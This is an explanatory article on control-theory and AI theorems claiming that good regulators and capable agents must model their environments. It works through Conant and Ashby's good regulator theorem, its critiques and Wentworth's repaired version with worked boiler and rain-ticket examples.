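# Theorems that competent agents and regulators must model their environments

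## What would it mean for an agent to need a model of its environment?

The rough conclusion of several theorems in control theory and artificial intelligence is that a system must contain a model of its surroundings if it keeps them in order or can reach many different goals in them. The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970) presented it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* and drew the corollary that a brain, insofar as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. The newest theorems concern artificial agents and bear on a long dispute with people, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who hold that the world is its own best model.

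The answer depends largely on the definitions of good performance and "model" in each theorem. The theorems' vocabulary comes partly from engineering and partly from the mathematics of decision-making. A thermostat is enough to introduce the engineering terms.

### The control loop

In a heated house, the house is the *plant*, the engineers' word for whatever is being controlled. The thermostat is the *regulator*, or controller, which chooses actions, in this case turning the boiler on or off. Its target may be a single temperature or a range, such as the 19 to 25 °C used in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). *Disturbances* are outside influences that push the temperature off target. Examples in lecture slides from the University of Illinois include doors opening and closing, changes in the temperature outside, and the number of people in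 the house.

An ordinary thermostat measures none of these, only the temperature of the room. It switches the boiler on when the reading is too low and off again once the room has warmed. This loop is an example of *feedback*, in which the regulator acts on the measured error, the difference between the actual state and the desired one. Feedback works whatever the cause of the error. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of course slides for chemical engineers, it also needs very little knowledge of the plant and no mathematical model of it, though a model can help the designer. But feedback acts only after an error has occurred, so it can't achieve perfect control even in theory.

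In *feedforward* the regulator acts on the measured cause instead. Put a sensor on the outside wall, and the heating can come on when the weather turns, before the room has cooled. But how much heat should it supply? The answer depends on how fast this particular house loses warmth and how much the boiler gives out. The Santa Barbara slides work through a case where such knowledge is in plain view. Two streams of liquid run into a tank, and the mixture flowing out should hold a fixed concentration *t* of some ingredient. The first stream has a steady flow *w*₁, but its concentration *x*₁ wanders, and that is the disturbance. The second has a constant concentration *x*₂, and the controller sets its flow, *w*₂. Since what goes into the tank must come out, the right setting is

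*w*₂ = *w*₁ (*t* − *x*₁) / (*x*₂ − *t*).

Say the target is 20%, the second stream is at 50%, and the first runs at 10 kg a minute. When the first stream is at 14%, the controller should add 2 kg a minute of the second. When the first drops to 5%, it should add 5 kg a minute. The controller never needs to measure the mixture coming out, because its formula is the tank's mass balance rearranged, which is a small model of the plant. If the model is wrong, for example because there is a leak, the mixture will be wrong too, and nothing in the controller will correct it. Engineers therefore normally run feedback alongside to correct for whatever the model misses.

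Conant and Ashby found both feedback and feedforward in the cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production after its blood cools, which is feedback. But when an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. Conant and Ashby thought feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and had mainly feedforward in mind when they framed their theorem, though they expected much of the argument to apply to feedback too. The difference matters because it is almost obvious that good control of the mixing tank needs a model, whereas the thermostat works without any obvious need for one.

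How well a regulator is doing can mean several things. One can ask whether the temperature stays in the permitted range, or how far it strays on average. Conant and Ashby chose *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise, and a coin with two heads has none. The best regulator by this measure is the one whose outcomes have the lowest entropy. Conant and Ashby liked the measure because it applies even when outcomes are categories rather than numbers, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. However, it ignores whether an outcome is good, so a room stuck at 5 °C has zero entropy, just like a room held at 21 °C.

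### Agents, policies and regret

Most of the theorems of the last few years are about agents that can be given different goals, unlike a thermostat with one fixed target. They use the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment by its *states*, the *actions* available to the agent, and a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken. It defines the agent as a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action based on what it has observed so far and its current goal. (In other papers the rule may give probabilities of actions, so that the agent can act at random.) The definition leaves out how the agent arrives at its action and what it is made of.

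Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes a toy environment with five positions in a row. The agent starts in the middle and can try to move left, which works with probability *p*_L, or right, which works with probability *p*_R. If a move fails, the agent stays where it is. A successful move outward from either end returns it to the middle. The agent's goal is to reach one of the ends and then return to the middle on the next step. An agent that always moves left will eventually reach the left end, and its next move then succeeds with probability *p*_L. Similarly, an agent that always moves right achieves the goal with probability *p*_R. No policy has a higher chance of success than the larger of *p*_L and *p*_R.

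*Regret* is the fraction by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. Suppose that *p*_L is 0.72 and *p*_R is 0.9. An agent that always goes left succeeds 72% of the time when 90% was possible, so its regret is 1 − 0.72/0.9 = 0.2. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then keeps to one direction succeeds 81% of the time, for a regret of 0.1. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines regret this way for a choice between two actions, and the "failure rate" of Richens and colleagues is an upper limit on the same quantity. Because regret is relative, an agent that succeeds at a task only one time in a hundred has no regret if no agent could do better.

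### Enough, or indispensable?

An agent with an accurate transition function and enough time to calculate can work out a good policy for any goal, so a model is *sufficient* for acting well. Control theory has long had such results. Nayebi points to the classical proofs that an agent which cannot see the full state of its environment can still act optimally by tracking how probable each possible state is. These proofs don't show that a model is necessary, because they don't rule out agents that act well without tracking those probabilities.

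*Necessity* is the stronger claim that no agent does well without a model. Conant and Ashby saw this claim as the new part of their theorem, which they wrote moved model-making "from optional to compulsory".

A proof can cover every possible agent by making no assumptions about how the agent is built. It assumes only that the agent is competent, which in the recent work means that its regret stays below some limit on some collection of goals, and derives a property that any agent this competent must have. Nayebi, following the alignment researcher John Wentworth, calls such results *selection theorems*. They let us infer something about a system's inner structure from the performance for which training, evolution or a designer selected it.

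The five positions are enough for a small example. Suppose an agent never acts at random and its regret on the out-and-back goal is at most 0.1. An observer who knows neither *p*_L nor *p*_R sets it the goal and finds that it always goes to the right-hand end and steps off from there. Its chance of success is therefore *p*_R. By assumption that is at least nine tenths of the best possible, so *p*_R must be at least nine tenths of *p*_L. The observer has learned this one coarse fact about the environment purely from the agent's behaviour on one goal. Richens and colleagues learn much more by setting many goals, each of which forces a choice between two courses of action.

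The agent in this example may never have compared the two probabilities. Its designer may have wired it to go right, or long training may have left it with the habit. Its policy still contains information about them. An *implicit world model* is whatever one can compute about the environment from the agent's policy, whether or not the agent uses it. Some readers will reasonably object that this is weaker than a model the agent consults, but it is what an argument from behaviour can establish without further assumptions.

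The conclusion also can't be stronger than the assumed competence supports. Theorems about perfect agents cover no machine anyone has built, while theorems about agents with low regret cover real machines, but only for the parts of the environment that their goals depend on. An agent can ignore any other part without performing worse, and Nayebi grants that no theorem of this sort can prove that an agent must register distinctions its goals never test.

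### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby tried to define "model" in general and gave up. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at a hundredth of its size is plainly a model. A relief model of Switzerland with the mountains exaggerated surely is too, and perhaps a subway map is, although only its connections are accurate. They also considered a net of conductors in which the flow of electrons mimics the flow of groundwater under Arizona, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They conceded that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

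One family of definitions is built on the *structure-preserving map*, which clocks can illustrate. A 24-hour clock runs from 0 to 23 and then returns to 0. A 12-hour clock runs from 0 to 11 (writing 0 for twelve) and then returns to 0. We can map the first onto the second by subtracting 12 from any hour that is 12 or more. Suppose the 24-hour clock is at 23. If we let an hour pass and then apply the map, 23 becomes 0, which maps to 0. If we apply the map first, 23 maps to 11, which becomes 0 an hour later. The two orders give the same result from every starting hour. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes this agreement as the core of its definition of a model, and adds that the map must reach every state of the model. The 12-hour clock meets both conditions, so it is a model of the 24-hour clock, though a coarser one that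 does not distinguish 3 in the morning from 3 in the afternoon.

Not every simplification of the 24-hour clock counts as a model of it. Suppose we replace the 12-hour clock with a lamp that is off before noon and on from noon until midnight. The lamp is off at both 3 and 11 in the morning, but an hour later it should be off in the first case and on in the second. No rule that uses only the lamp's present state can produce both results. A lamp that switches every hour does count as a model under the definition, because it mirrors whether the hour is odd or even, but it is nearly useless for telling the time. A structure-preserving map therefore shows that one system mirrors something about another, but not how much.

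Other authors use the word "model" differently. For Richens and colleagues, a *world model* is an approximation of the transition function with a known limit on its error, so it must include the effects of actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require a world model to represent only the present state of the world, but it must be inside the network, where some simple function can read it off. Virgo and colleagues distinguish *being* a model, as the 12-hour clock is, from *having* a model, which on their account means that an observer can consistently describe the system as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them.

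These differences determine whether a given claim is true. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. It is always right, so it has a model of the game under a definition based only on accuracy. They think it is unhelpful to call this a model, and under their own definition perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a program has one. "Every good regulator has a model" is true without exception in the sense used by Virgo and colleagues, who accept that even a doorstop then has a trivial model. The claim does have exceptions in the sense of the 1970 theorem, which uses "is" instead of "has". Conant and Ashby identified these exceptions as regulators that perform as well as any other but are needlessly complicated. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats a common criticism of that theorem, that it defines both "model"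 and "goodness" loosely. Baltieri and colleagues doubt more generally whether control theorists and cognitive scientists mean the same mathematical object when they speak of internal models.

The results run as follows. Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, and Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham the internal model principle in 1976. After a long gap, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem about causal models in 2024. The theorem of Richens and colleagues on agents with many goals followed in 2025, as did the one by Virgo and colleagues on regulators in general. In 2026 came extensions to less idealised agents, from Cifuentes in February, Nayebi in March, and, in June, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*

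## What did Conant and Ashby prove in 1970?

The good regulator theorem treats regulation as a single event. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances, *D*, are the bird's angle of approach, the direction of the wind and any awkwardness in the hunter's stance. They act on the bird and the gun, which form the system, *S*. The regulator, *R*, consists of the relevant events in the hunter's brain. System and regulator together determine the outcome, *Z*, which is a hit or a miss. The scheme can cover processes with memory, but only if one defines these variables to include earlier events.

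The proof needs a list of system states, each with a fixed probability, and a table that gives the outcome for every combination of state and action. It does not use the disturbances. The regulator is just a set of probabilities, one for each action in each system state. An *optimal* regulator is one whose outcomes have the lowest entropy the table allows, which makes them as predictable as possible.

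Take a house whose boiler has three settings. The weather is mild on half of all days, cold on a quarter and freezing on a quarter, and the table of outcomes is this:

| Weather | Boiler off | Boiler low | Boiler high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | comfortable | comfortable | hot |
| Cold | chilly | comfortable | hot |
| Freezing | chilly | chilly | comfortable |

Conant and Ashby proved that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's states. A rule *h* assigns exactly one action to each system state, and the regulator always follows it, so *R* = *h*(*S*).

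### The proof

Most of the proof establishes the lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given system state must lead to the same outcome.

To see why, suppose a regulator does the right thing on mild and freezing days but tosses a coin on cold days between low and high. The house is then comfortable seven days in eight and hot on the eighth, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. If the regulator always chose low on cold days instead, the house would always be comfortable and the entropy would be zero. (Always choosing high would be a change for the worse. The house would be hot one day in four, and the entropy would rise to about 0.81 bits.)

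The general argument has the same form. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces outcome *z*₁ and sometimes *z*₂. By taking one action slightly more often and the other slightly less, it can shift probability from one outcome to the other without affecting anything else. Let *q* be the total probability of the two outcomes and *x* the share of it that belongs to *z*₁. The entropy is then

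*H*(*Z*) = *q* · *b*(*x*) + terms that do not depend on *x*, where *b*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*).

The function *b* is the entropy of a biased coin. It is highest when *x* is one half and decreases on either side, so making the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal always lowers the total. If *z*₁ is likelier, the regulator should produce it more often, and if the two are equally likely, a shift either way will help. A regulator that mixes outcomes within a state can therefore always improve, so it isn't optimal.

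The lemma still lets an optimal regulator mix *actions*, provided they lead to the same outcome. On mild days the house is comfortable with the boiler off or on low, and a regulator that tosses a coin between them still has an entropy of zero. But the coin does no good. One can pick either action, give it a probability of one, and leave the outcomes exactly as they were. Doing this for every state produces a regulator that never randomises, which is to say a function. In the example there are two ways to do it:

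| Weather | Optimal, with a coin | Simplest, version 1 | Simplest, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | off or low | off | low |
| Cold | low | low | low |
| Freezing | high | high | high |

One could tell the weather from the boiler's setting in version 1, but in version 2 one could not use it to tell mild weather from cold.

"Simplest" here means only that the regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state, regardless of the regulator's size or how much it calculates. A controller that chose between off and low by the day of the week, in the same weather, would count as needlessly complex, because in a description that includes only the weather, its choice looks the same as a coin flip.

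Conant and Ashby also assume, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves a broader version of the theorem without this assumption.

Conant and Ashby point out that the result is useful in practice, because anyone looking for the best regulator need only consider functions from states to actions. For the boiler, there are 27 such functions (three choices in each of three states) but infinitely many possible mixtures.

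### From a function to a model

Conant and Ashby exempted needlessly complex regulators, such as the boiler control with the coin, although their title refers to every good regulator. Virgo and colleagues conclude that, even on its own terms, the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models.

Part of this weaker claim is true by definition. A regulator counts as simplest when it has no randomness, and a regulator without randomness is a function of the state. The proof adds that giving up randomness never makes the best achievable regulation worse, so at least one of the best regulators is always a function of the state. Richens and Everitt (2024) read the theorem this way in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, writing that "some imagination is needed" to get from it to the usual lesson about models, since technically it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic,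 and possibly trivial, function of the system's state.

How trivial can the function be? Insulate the house, so that the low setting is enough even in freezing weather. Only one entry in the table changes:

| Weather | Boiler off | Boiler low | Boiler high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | comfortable | comfortable | hot |
| Cold | chilly | comfortable | hot |
| Freezing | chilly | **comfortable** | comfortable |

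A regulator that leaves the boiler on low all year now keeps the house comfortable every day. It is optimal, it never randomises, and its action is a constant function of the weather. By the theorem's standard it is therefore a model of the weather, even though the weather has no effect on what it does. Version 1 from the earlier table, which uses three different settings, is also still optimal. Neither regulator randomises, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

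The insulated house is a counterexample to the abstract of the 1970 paper, if one takes its words in their usual sense. According to the abstract, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be *isomorphic* with the system. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a perfect match of structure that works in both directions. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, another forum post, observes that the paper's definition is far weaker and requires only that one can calculate the regulator's behaviour from the system's. Under that definition, a constant function is "isomorphic" to anything. A real isomorphism would also let one recover the system's state from the regulator's action. The post's own counterexample is a problem in which the system's state makes no difference to the outcome, so the regulator need not use the state and nobody could recover it from the action.

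The previous section's lamp, which is on from noon to midnight, is not a model of a 24-hour clock, but it would pass the 1970 theorem's test because its state is a function of the hour. Virgo and colleagues describe Conant and Ashby's idea of a model as a coarse-grained copy that behaves like the original. The 1970 paper does review definitions of that kind for machines that change state, but nothing changes state in the theorem itself, so the function *h* has no sequence of events to preserve.

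A regulator can also track the system perfectly and still be a poor model of it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls Conant and Ashby's notion of a model "rather silly", because the system could be very complex while the regulator just copies its input to its output. Wentworth then proposes a repaired theorem.

*On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* (Erdogan, 2021), a note based on a tutorial about the theorem, gives the clearest translation into the terms of modern AI. What Conant and Ashby call a model is a *policy* in reinforcement learning, and their problem is a one-step reinforcement-learning problem. A model in reinforcement learning is an approximation of the transition function, which also covers actions the agent would never choose. For the boiler, this would be the whole table of nine outcomes. Version 1 of the regulator contains only three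 instructions, and nobody could work out from them what the high setting does on a mild day.

The difference matters because people cite the theorem in favour of *model-based* methods, in which a program learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. *Model-free* methods learn a policy directly by trial and reward. As Erdogan points out, model-free methods solve essentially the same problem that the theorem addresses, but over many steps, so they would count as model-based by Conant and Ashby's standard. The theorem therefore can't show which approach is better.

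### Predictable is not the same as good

Conant and Ashby begin with a more natural idea of success. At an airport, for example, some possible events are good and the rest are bad, and a good regulator keeps events within the good set regardless of snow or traffic. The theorem, however, measures success by entropy, which doesn't depend on which events are good.

If the house had no insulation and was also draughty, it would be chilly even on mild days with the boiler off. A regulator that never turned the boiler on would then always leave the house chilly. This result is perfectly predictable, so the regulator would tie for first place with one that kept the house comfortable every day. Conant and Ashby set aside cases like this, where the two regulators produce different distributions of outcomes, but the more general proof covers them. Erdogan makes the same objection with an agent that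 can close its eyes, which is an optimal policy if it always leads to the same final state.

Still, low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, although it is not enough. The discussion under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* includes the example of a thermostat that achieves an average of 25 °C by letting the room range evenly from −25 to 75 °C. A better thermostat would keep the temperature in a narrow band around 25 °C, which would give it lower entropy.

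The theorem's use of entropy as its measure is a less serious problem than the triviality of the function. Entropy is easy to replace with a goal, and Erdogan thinks the theorem would still hold. But this change would not rule out the constant regulator in the insulated house, since it already keeps the house comfortable.

### What the regulator already knows

The proof describes a regulator by the probability of each action given the state of the system, which assumes that the regulator can respond to every difference between states. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten binary digits. If the regulator can see only the first five, the original theorem does not apply.

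This is a large assumption for a theorem about models. One of the main reasons for an animal or a machine to have a model is that it can't see everything that matters and has to infer the rest from what it can see. A regulator that already has the full state can look up the right action without inferring anything.

Conant and Ashby do have a stronger claim for one arrangement, in which the regulator and the system both respond to the same disturbance. Write *σ*(*i*) for the state that disturbance *i* produces in the system, and *ρ*(*i*) for the regulator's response to it. The simplest optimal regulator then satisfies

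*ρ*(*i*) = *h*(*σ*(*i*)) for every disturbance *i*.

Suppose a boiler control is connected to a thermometer and a wind gauge outside. A still night and a slightly warmer but windy night may drain the same amount of heat from the house, and so put it in the same state. The simplest optimal regulator must use the same setting on both nights, even though its instruments show different readings. It must therefore group together all the combinations of wind and temperature that have the same effect on the house. This is closer to what most people mean by a model, because the regulator's responses reflect something about how the house works. Even so, a regulator that is always on low also satisfies the equation, because it puts every night into one group.

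In the other arrangement, the regulator learns of the disturbance only through its effect on the system. This is regulation by error, or feedback, which Conant and Ashby consider inferior. Conant had argued in 1969 that such regulation can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. Intuitively, if the outcome never varied, the regulator would have no error to act on. Conant and Ashby regard the cow's feedback reflex as only a reserve, and add that higher organisms have evolved towards regulation that uses information about causes.

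The argument shows only that feedback can't be perfect, not that it works badly. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C fails if the aim is a constant temperature, but it succeeds completely if the aim is to stay within that range.

Conant and Ashby hold that the theorem applies to both arrangements, but for feedback it has almost no content. If all the regulator's information comes from the system, any regulator that doesn't randomise is automatically a function of what the system does. A thermostat's switching is a function of the room's temperature, and the thermostat is a model of the room only in that sense. A critic discussing the LessWrong post goes further and argues that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats, since a real one holds the room at whatever temperature the user has set "without modelling or learning anything". The post's author replies that the theorem is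 a toy model and describes optimal behaviour, not how to build or train a controller.

### The paper's own qualifications

Some readers have found it hard to work out what the theorem is. The mathematician John Baez wrote in a January 2016 blog post that he got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He offered a guess at its essential core. His complaint about the exposition is fair, since Conant and Ashby write just before the theorem that it holds under "very broad conditions" which they state in the proof, and the reader has to collect these from several paragraphs, but the proof is sound. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* criticizes the writing more harshly than Baez does, but accepts that the theorem is correct and calls it trivial.

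Conant and Ashby warn in the introduction that their title's claim needs essential qualifications, and the abstract covers only regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". They admit that "isomorphism" has about as many possible definitions as "model", and present their own as one case worth stating. They also explain that if the probabilities of the system's states drift slowly over time, the best function drifts with them, so the regulator needs a model that changes too.

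Conant and Ashby make a bolder claim in the paper's closing discussion. They write that successful regulation, in the wide class of cases they have specified, implies that someone has built a sufficiently similar model or that one has developed as the regulator improved. They hope to found a "theoretical neurology" on this. Just as engineers who understand pumps can measure the heart's efficiency, people who understand regulation could measure how efficiently a brain models what it regulates. "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment," they write, having limited the claim in the previous sentence to regulators that meet the paper's conditions. But even for a brain that met all of those conditions, the theorem would establish only that it gives one fixed response to each state of its surroundings, as a simple reflex can.

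## Can the good regulator theorem be repaired?

A regulator that sees the whole system and always faces the same task needs only a fixed response to each observation. So in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth first hides part of the system from the regulator, then scores outcomes by how good they are, and finally has the regulator learn its task only after it has stored what it saw. Only the last change leads to a theorem about something inside the regulator.

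### Acting on incomplete information

Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof gives the regulator the system's state, *S*, whereas Wentworth gives it an observation, *X*. If *X* determines *S*, as in the boiler control example with a thermometer and a wind gauge outside, the original proof still works. Wentworth thinks this is what Conant and Ashby intended.

Usually an observation leaves some doubt about the state. What matters then is the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each state of the system in light of the observation. Wentworth also replaces entropy with *expected utility*. Each outcome gets a number for how good it is, and the best regulator is the one with the highest average. If *u*(*r*, *s*) is the utility of taking action *r* in state *s*, the best action after observation *x* is the one that maximises

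Σ*ₛ* P(*s* | *x*) · *u*(*r*, *s*).

The observation affects this sum only through the posterior, P(*s* | *x*), so the regulator gains nothing by responding differently to two observations with the same posterior. If it never varies its actions needlessly, its action is a function of the posterior.

The regulator doesn't have to calculate the posterior, because a table that lists an action for each observation would produce the same behaviour. The regulator that leaves the boiler on low all year also still passes the test.

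Wentworth was unsure whether the result would also hold for entropy. A regulator that maximises utility can choose the best action for each observation separately, but entropy depends on all the outcomes together. Suppose a house is always chilly after one observation and always comfortable after another. The outcome is certain given either observation, but if the two observations are equally common, the overall entropy is 1 bit. The best response to one observation can therefore depend on the response to the other.

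Alfred Harwood showed in 2025 that the result does hold for entropy. The proof, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, allows for noisy observations and for outcomes that depend partly on chance. It relies on the fact that a mixture of two probability distributions has at least the average of their entropies, and more than the average if they differ. Suppose the regulator responds to some observation with action *a* with probability *q*, and otherwise with action *b*. Keep its responses to all other observations fixed. Let *P*ₐ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always chose *a* here, and *P*_b the distribution if it always chose *b*. Then

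*H*(*q* *P*ₐ + (1 − *q*) *P*_b) ≥ *q* *H*(*P*ₐ) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*P*_b).

At least one of the two fixed choices is therefore as good as the mixture, and strictly better unless *P*ₐ and *P*_b are the same, in which case the randomness is unnecessary. A similar argument applies to two observations with the same posterior. If the regulator responds to one with *a* and to the other with *b*, the outcomes are distributed as if it had chosen between *a* and *b* by tossing a weighted coin. The simplest optimal regulator must therefore treat the two observations alike. Harwood stresses that this is still a result about behaviour, from which we can infer almost nothing about the regulator's internal structure.

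### Storing data before the task is known

In Wentworth's final version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first sees *X* and stores something about it in a memory, *M*. Later a signal *Y* selects the task, which Wentworth calls a "game". *Y* carries no information about the system's state. The regulator must choose its action using only *M* and *Y*, because *X* is no longer available.

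The theorem has three further conditions:

- The regulator acts optimally in every task.
- Its memory holds as little information as optimal action allows.
- The set of tasks is "sufficiently rich", which means that for any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one task in which the best actions differ.

Under these conditions, for any two early observations *x* and *x*′,

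*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′) exactly when P(*S* | *x*) = P(*S* | *x*′).

The proof is short. Suppose the posteriors differ. By the richness condition, some task then calls for a different action after *x* than after *x*′. If both observations left the memory in the same state, the regulator would behave the same way in that task after either of them, and so would fall short after at least one. An optimal regulator must therefore store them differently. Now suppose the posteriors are the same. Every task then has the same best action after both observations, so the regulator would never need to tell them apart, and the smallest memory merges them. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal way to behave, but says that the conclusion survives without this.)

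The states of the memory therefore correspond one to one with the posteriors that the early data can produce. This is a much more demanding sense of "model" than the 1970 theorem's, because a memory that never changes doesn't qualify if more than one posterior is possible. But Wentworth's model is narrower than the world models of Richens and colleagues. It represents how likely each state of the system is, and doesn't have to include what each action would lead to.

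### An example with rain

Suppose that one evening an agent looks for signs of rain. The next morning, when the signs have gone, it can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains that day. The price of the ticket is the later signal. The agent's average gain from buying is £1 times the chance of rain, minus the price.

| Evening sign | Share of evenings | Chance of rain | Ticket at 50p | Ticket at 70p |
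|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling barometer | 1/4 | 80% | buy (gain 30p) | buy (gain 10p) |
| Halo round the moon | 1/4 | 80% | buy (gain 30p) | buy (gain 10p) |
| Cloud at sunset | 1/2 | 60% | buy (gain 10p) | refuse (buying loses 10p) |

If the price is always 50p, the agent should buy every morning, so the barometer and the cloud can share a memory state even though they give different odds of rain. In fact, the agent needs no memory.

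If the price may also be 70p, the agent has to remember something. If it still stores all three signs in the same way, it can't tell an 80% chance from a 60% chance on a 70p morning. The two are equally common, so the average chance is 70%, and the agent breaks even on average whether it buys or not. An agent that stored the difference would buy only at 80% and gain an average of 5p per 70p morning.

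At any price, the best decision is the same whether the agent saw the barometer or the halo, so the smallest sufficient memory doesn't record which of the two it saw. This memory has two equally common states and holds 1 bit. Recording which of the three signs the agent saw would take 1.5 bits and earn it no more money.

The two memory states could be two positions of a switch, and the same switch would work in a town where the signs meant 90% and 65% instead of 80% and 60%. The 2023 forum post *Natural Abstraction* uses this point to correct Wentworth's claim that the memory has to store exactly the posterior. Different systems can lead to the same optimal memory, so nobody can work out the posterior from the memory alone. The rest of the information is in the policy, which determines what the agent does in each memory state. If the agent is ready for every possible task, the memory and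 the policy together contain the full posterior. The agent need not learn the information in the policy from its observations, since a designer could build it in.

### Why the tasks must vary

Two ticket prices were enough in the example because only two posteriors were possible. More posteriors would require more prices, but having many tasks isn't enough by itself. Suppose rain has a 60% chance after either of two evening signs. The remaining 40% is dry weather after the first sign and snow after the second. Rain tickets would give the agent no reason to tell the signs apart, whatever their price, but a single snow ticket at 20p would.

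*Natural Abstraction* connects this condition to an older result, Blackwell's informativeness theorem. Under this theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible objective exactly when the second source's signals can be generated from the first's, perhaps with some added randomness. For example, a thermometer's exact reading is at least as useful as a light that shows whether the temperature is below freezing, because anyone with the reading can work out what the light would show. Wentworth's smallest memory is the most compact one that is at least as good as any other memory for every objective that depends on the system's state.

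The proof depends mostly on the richness condition, which guarantees that an agent that ignores any difference between posteriors will perform worse in at least one task. An optimal agent therefore ignores none of these differences. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies this condition, which the 1970 theorem lacks.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a forum post responding to Wentworth's, argues that an agent with a fixed objective only needs to model how much utility each policy would bring. If it can calculate that efficiently, it can find a good policy, and a model of the environment "does not seem so important". A reply, evidently by Wentworth, fully endorses this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorses it for the repaired one.

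The objection is correct for a fixed objective. An agent that only trades rain tickets can store what a rain ticket is worth and ignore the chance of snow. But suppose it will be offered a ticket on rain, snow or dry weather, and doesn't know in advance which one or at what price. It could still store only the value of each ticket. Since each ticket pays £1 if that weather occurs, its value in pounds is the probability of that weather, so the list of values is the posterior distribution. With enough variety in the tasks, an agent that stores values for all of them also stores a model of the system's state.

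Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a parallel result about transition functions. A planning agent uses its model to calculate how good its next state will be on average, under a given policy and a given way of valuing states. For a limited set of policies and ways of valuing states, many inaccurate models give exactly the right answers. Adding to either set can only rule models out, and with enough variety in both, only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues conclude from the limited case that an agent with little capacity should use it for a model that is right for its intended use, even if the model is wrong about other things. Their result doesn't show that an agent needs a model, because it assumes the agent plans with one.

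*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) finds that an optimal policy for even one fixed reward carries *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, but this is well short of a full model.

### What the repaired theorem still assumes

Wentworth's theorem covers only agents that act optimally. Suppose two equally common signs give an 80% and a 79% chance of rain. At 79.5p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth buying only after the first sign, but an agent that merged the two signs would lose only a quarter of a penny on an average morning. A very slightly imperfect agent could therefore ignore the difference. Nayebi later proved a version for imperfect agents, which shows that they do worse when they merge histories that call for opposite and confident bets.

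Only half of the result depends on the assumption of minimal memory. Any optimal agent facing a rich enough set of tasks must store observations differently if they lead to different posteriors, no matter how much memory it has. But an agent with unlimited memory could do this by keeping a complete record of its observations. An agent with minimal memory must discard whatever is irrelevant to the system's state, which leaves a summary of that state. Real agents have limited memory, but a limit doesn't ensure that they store only what they need.

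A memory can also be too small to hold the posterior. Suppose the example also includes a clear evening with a 20% chance of rain, and the agent has only two memory states. It should use them to separate the clear evenings from the rest if tickets usually cost 40p, but to separate the evenings with an 80% chance of rain from the rest if tickets usually cost 70p. *Natural Abstraction* shows more generally that when a memory is too small for optimal action in every task, no single way of using it is best for every objective. It also describes an objective for which the best three-state memory and the best four-state memory have no information in common, so a smaller memory doesn't always hold a coarser version of what a larger one would.

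Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent comes already divided into early data, a memory and a later signal. In a follow-up post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth says that the theorem assumes this division and then justifies calling one of the parts the model. It can't be used to find the memory in an agent whose parts nobody has labelled. Many agents observe and act continuously, so someone would have to decide where the early data end and the later signal begins. The early data must also be out of reach when the agent acts. If the barometer still shows the evening's reading in the morning, the agent can check it before buying a ticket and doesn't need to remember the reading overnight.

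## Why must a controller that cancels disturbances exactly reproduce their source?

Wentworth's regulator observes first and acts later, whereas a heating controller does both continuously and may measure only the error. Although Conant and Ashby considered this kind of feedback inferior, engineers routinely build feedback controllers whose error falls to zero and stays there until conditions change. The *internal model principle* describes what such a controller must contain.

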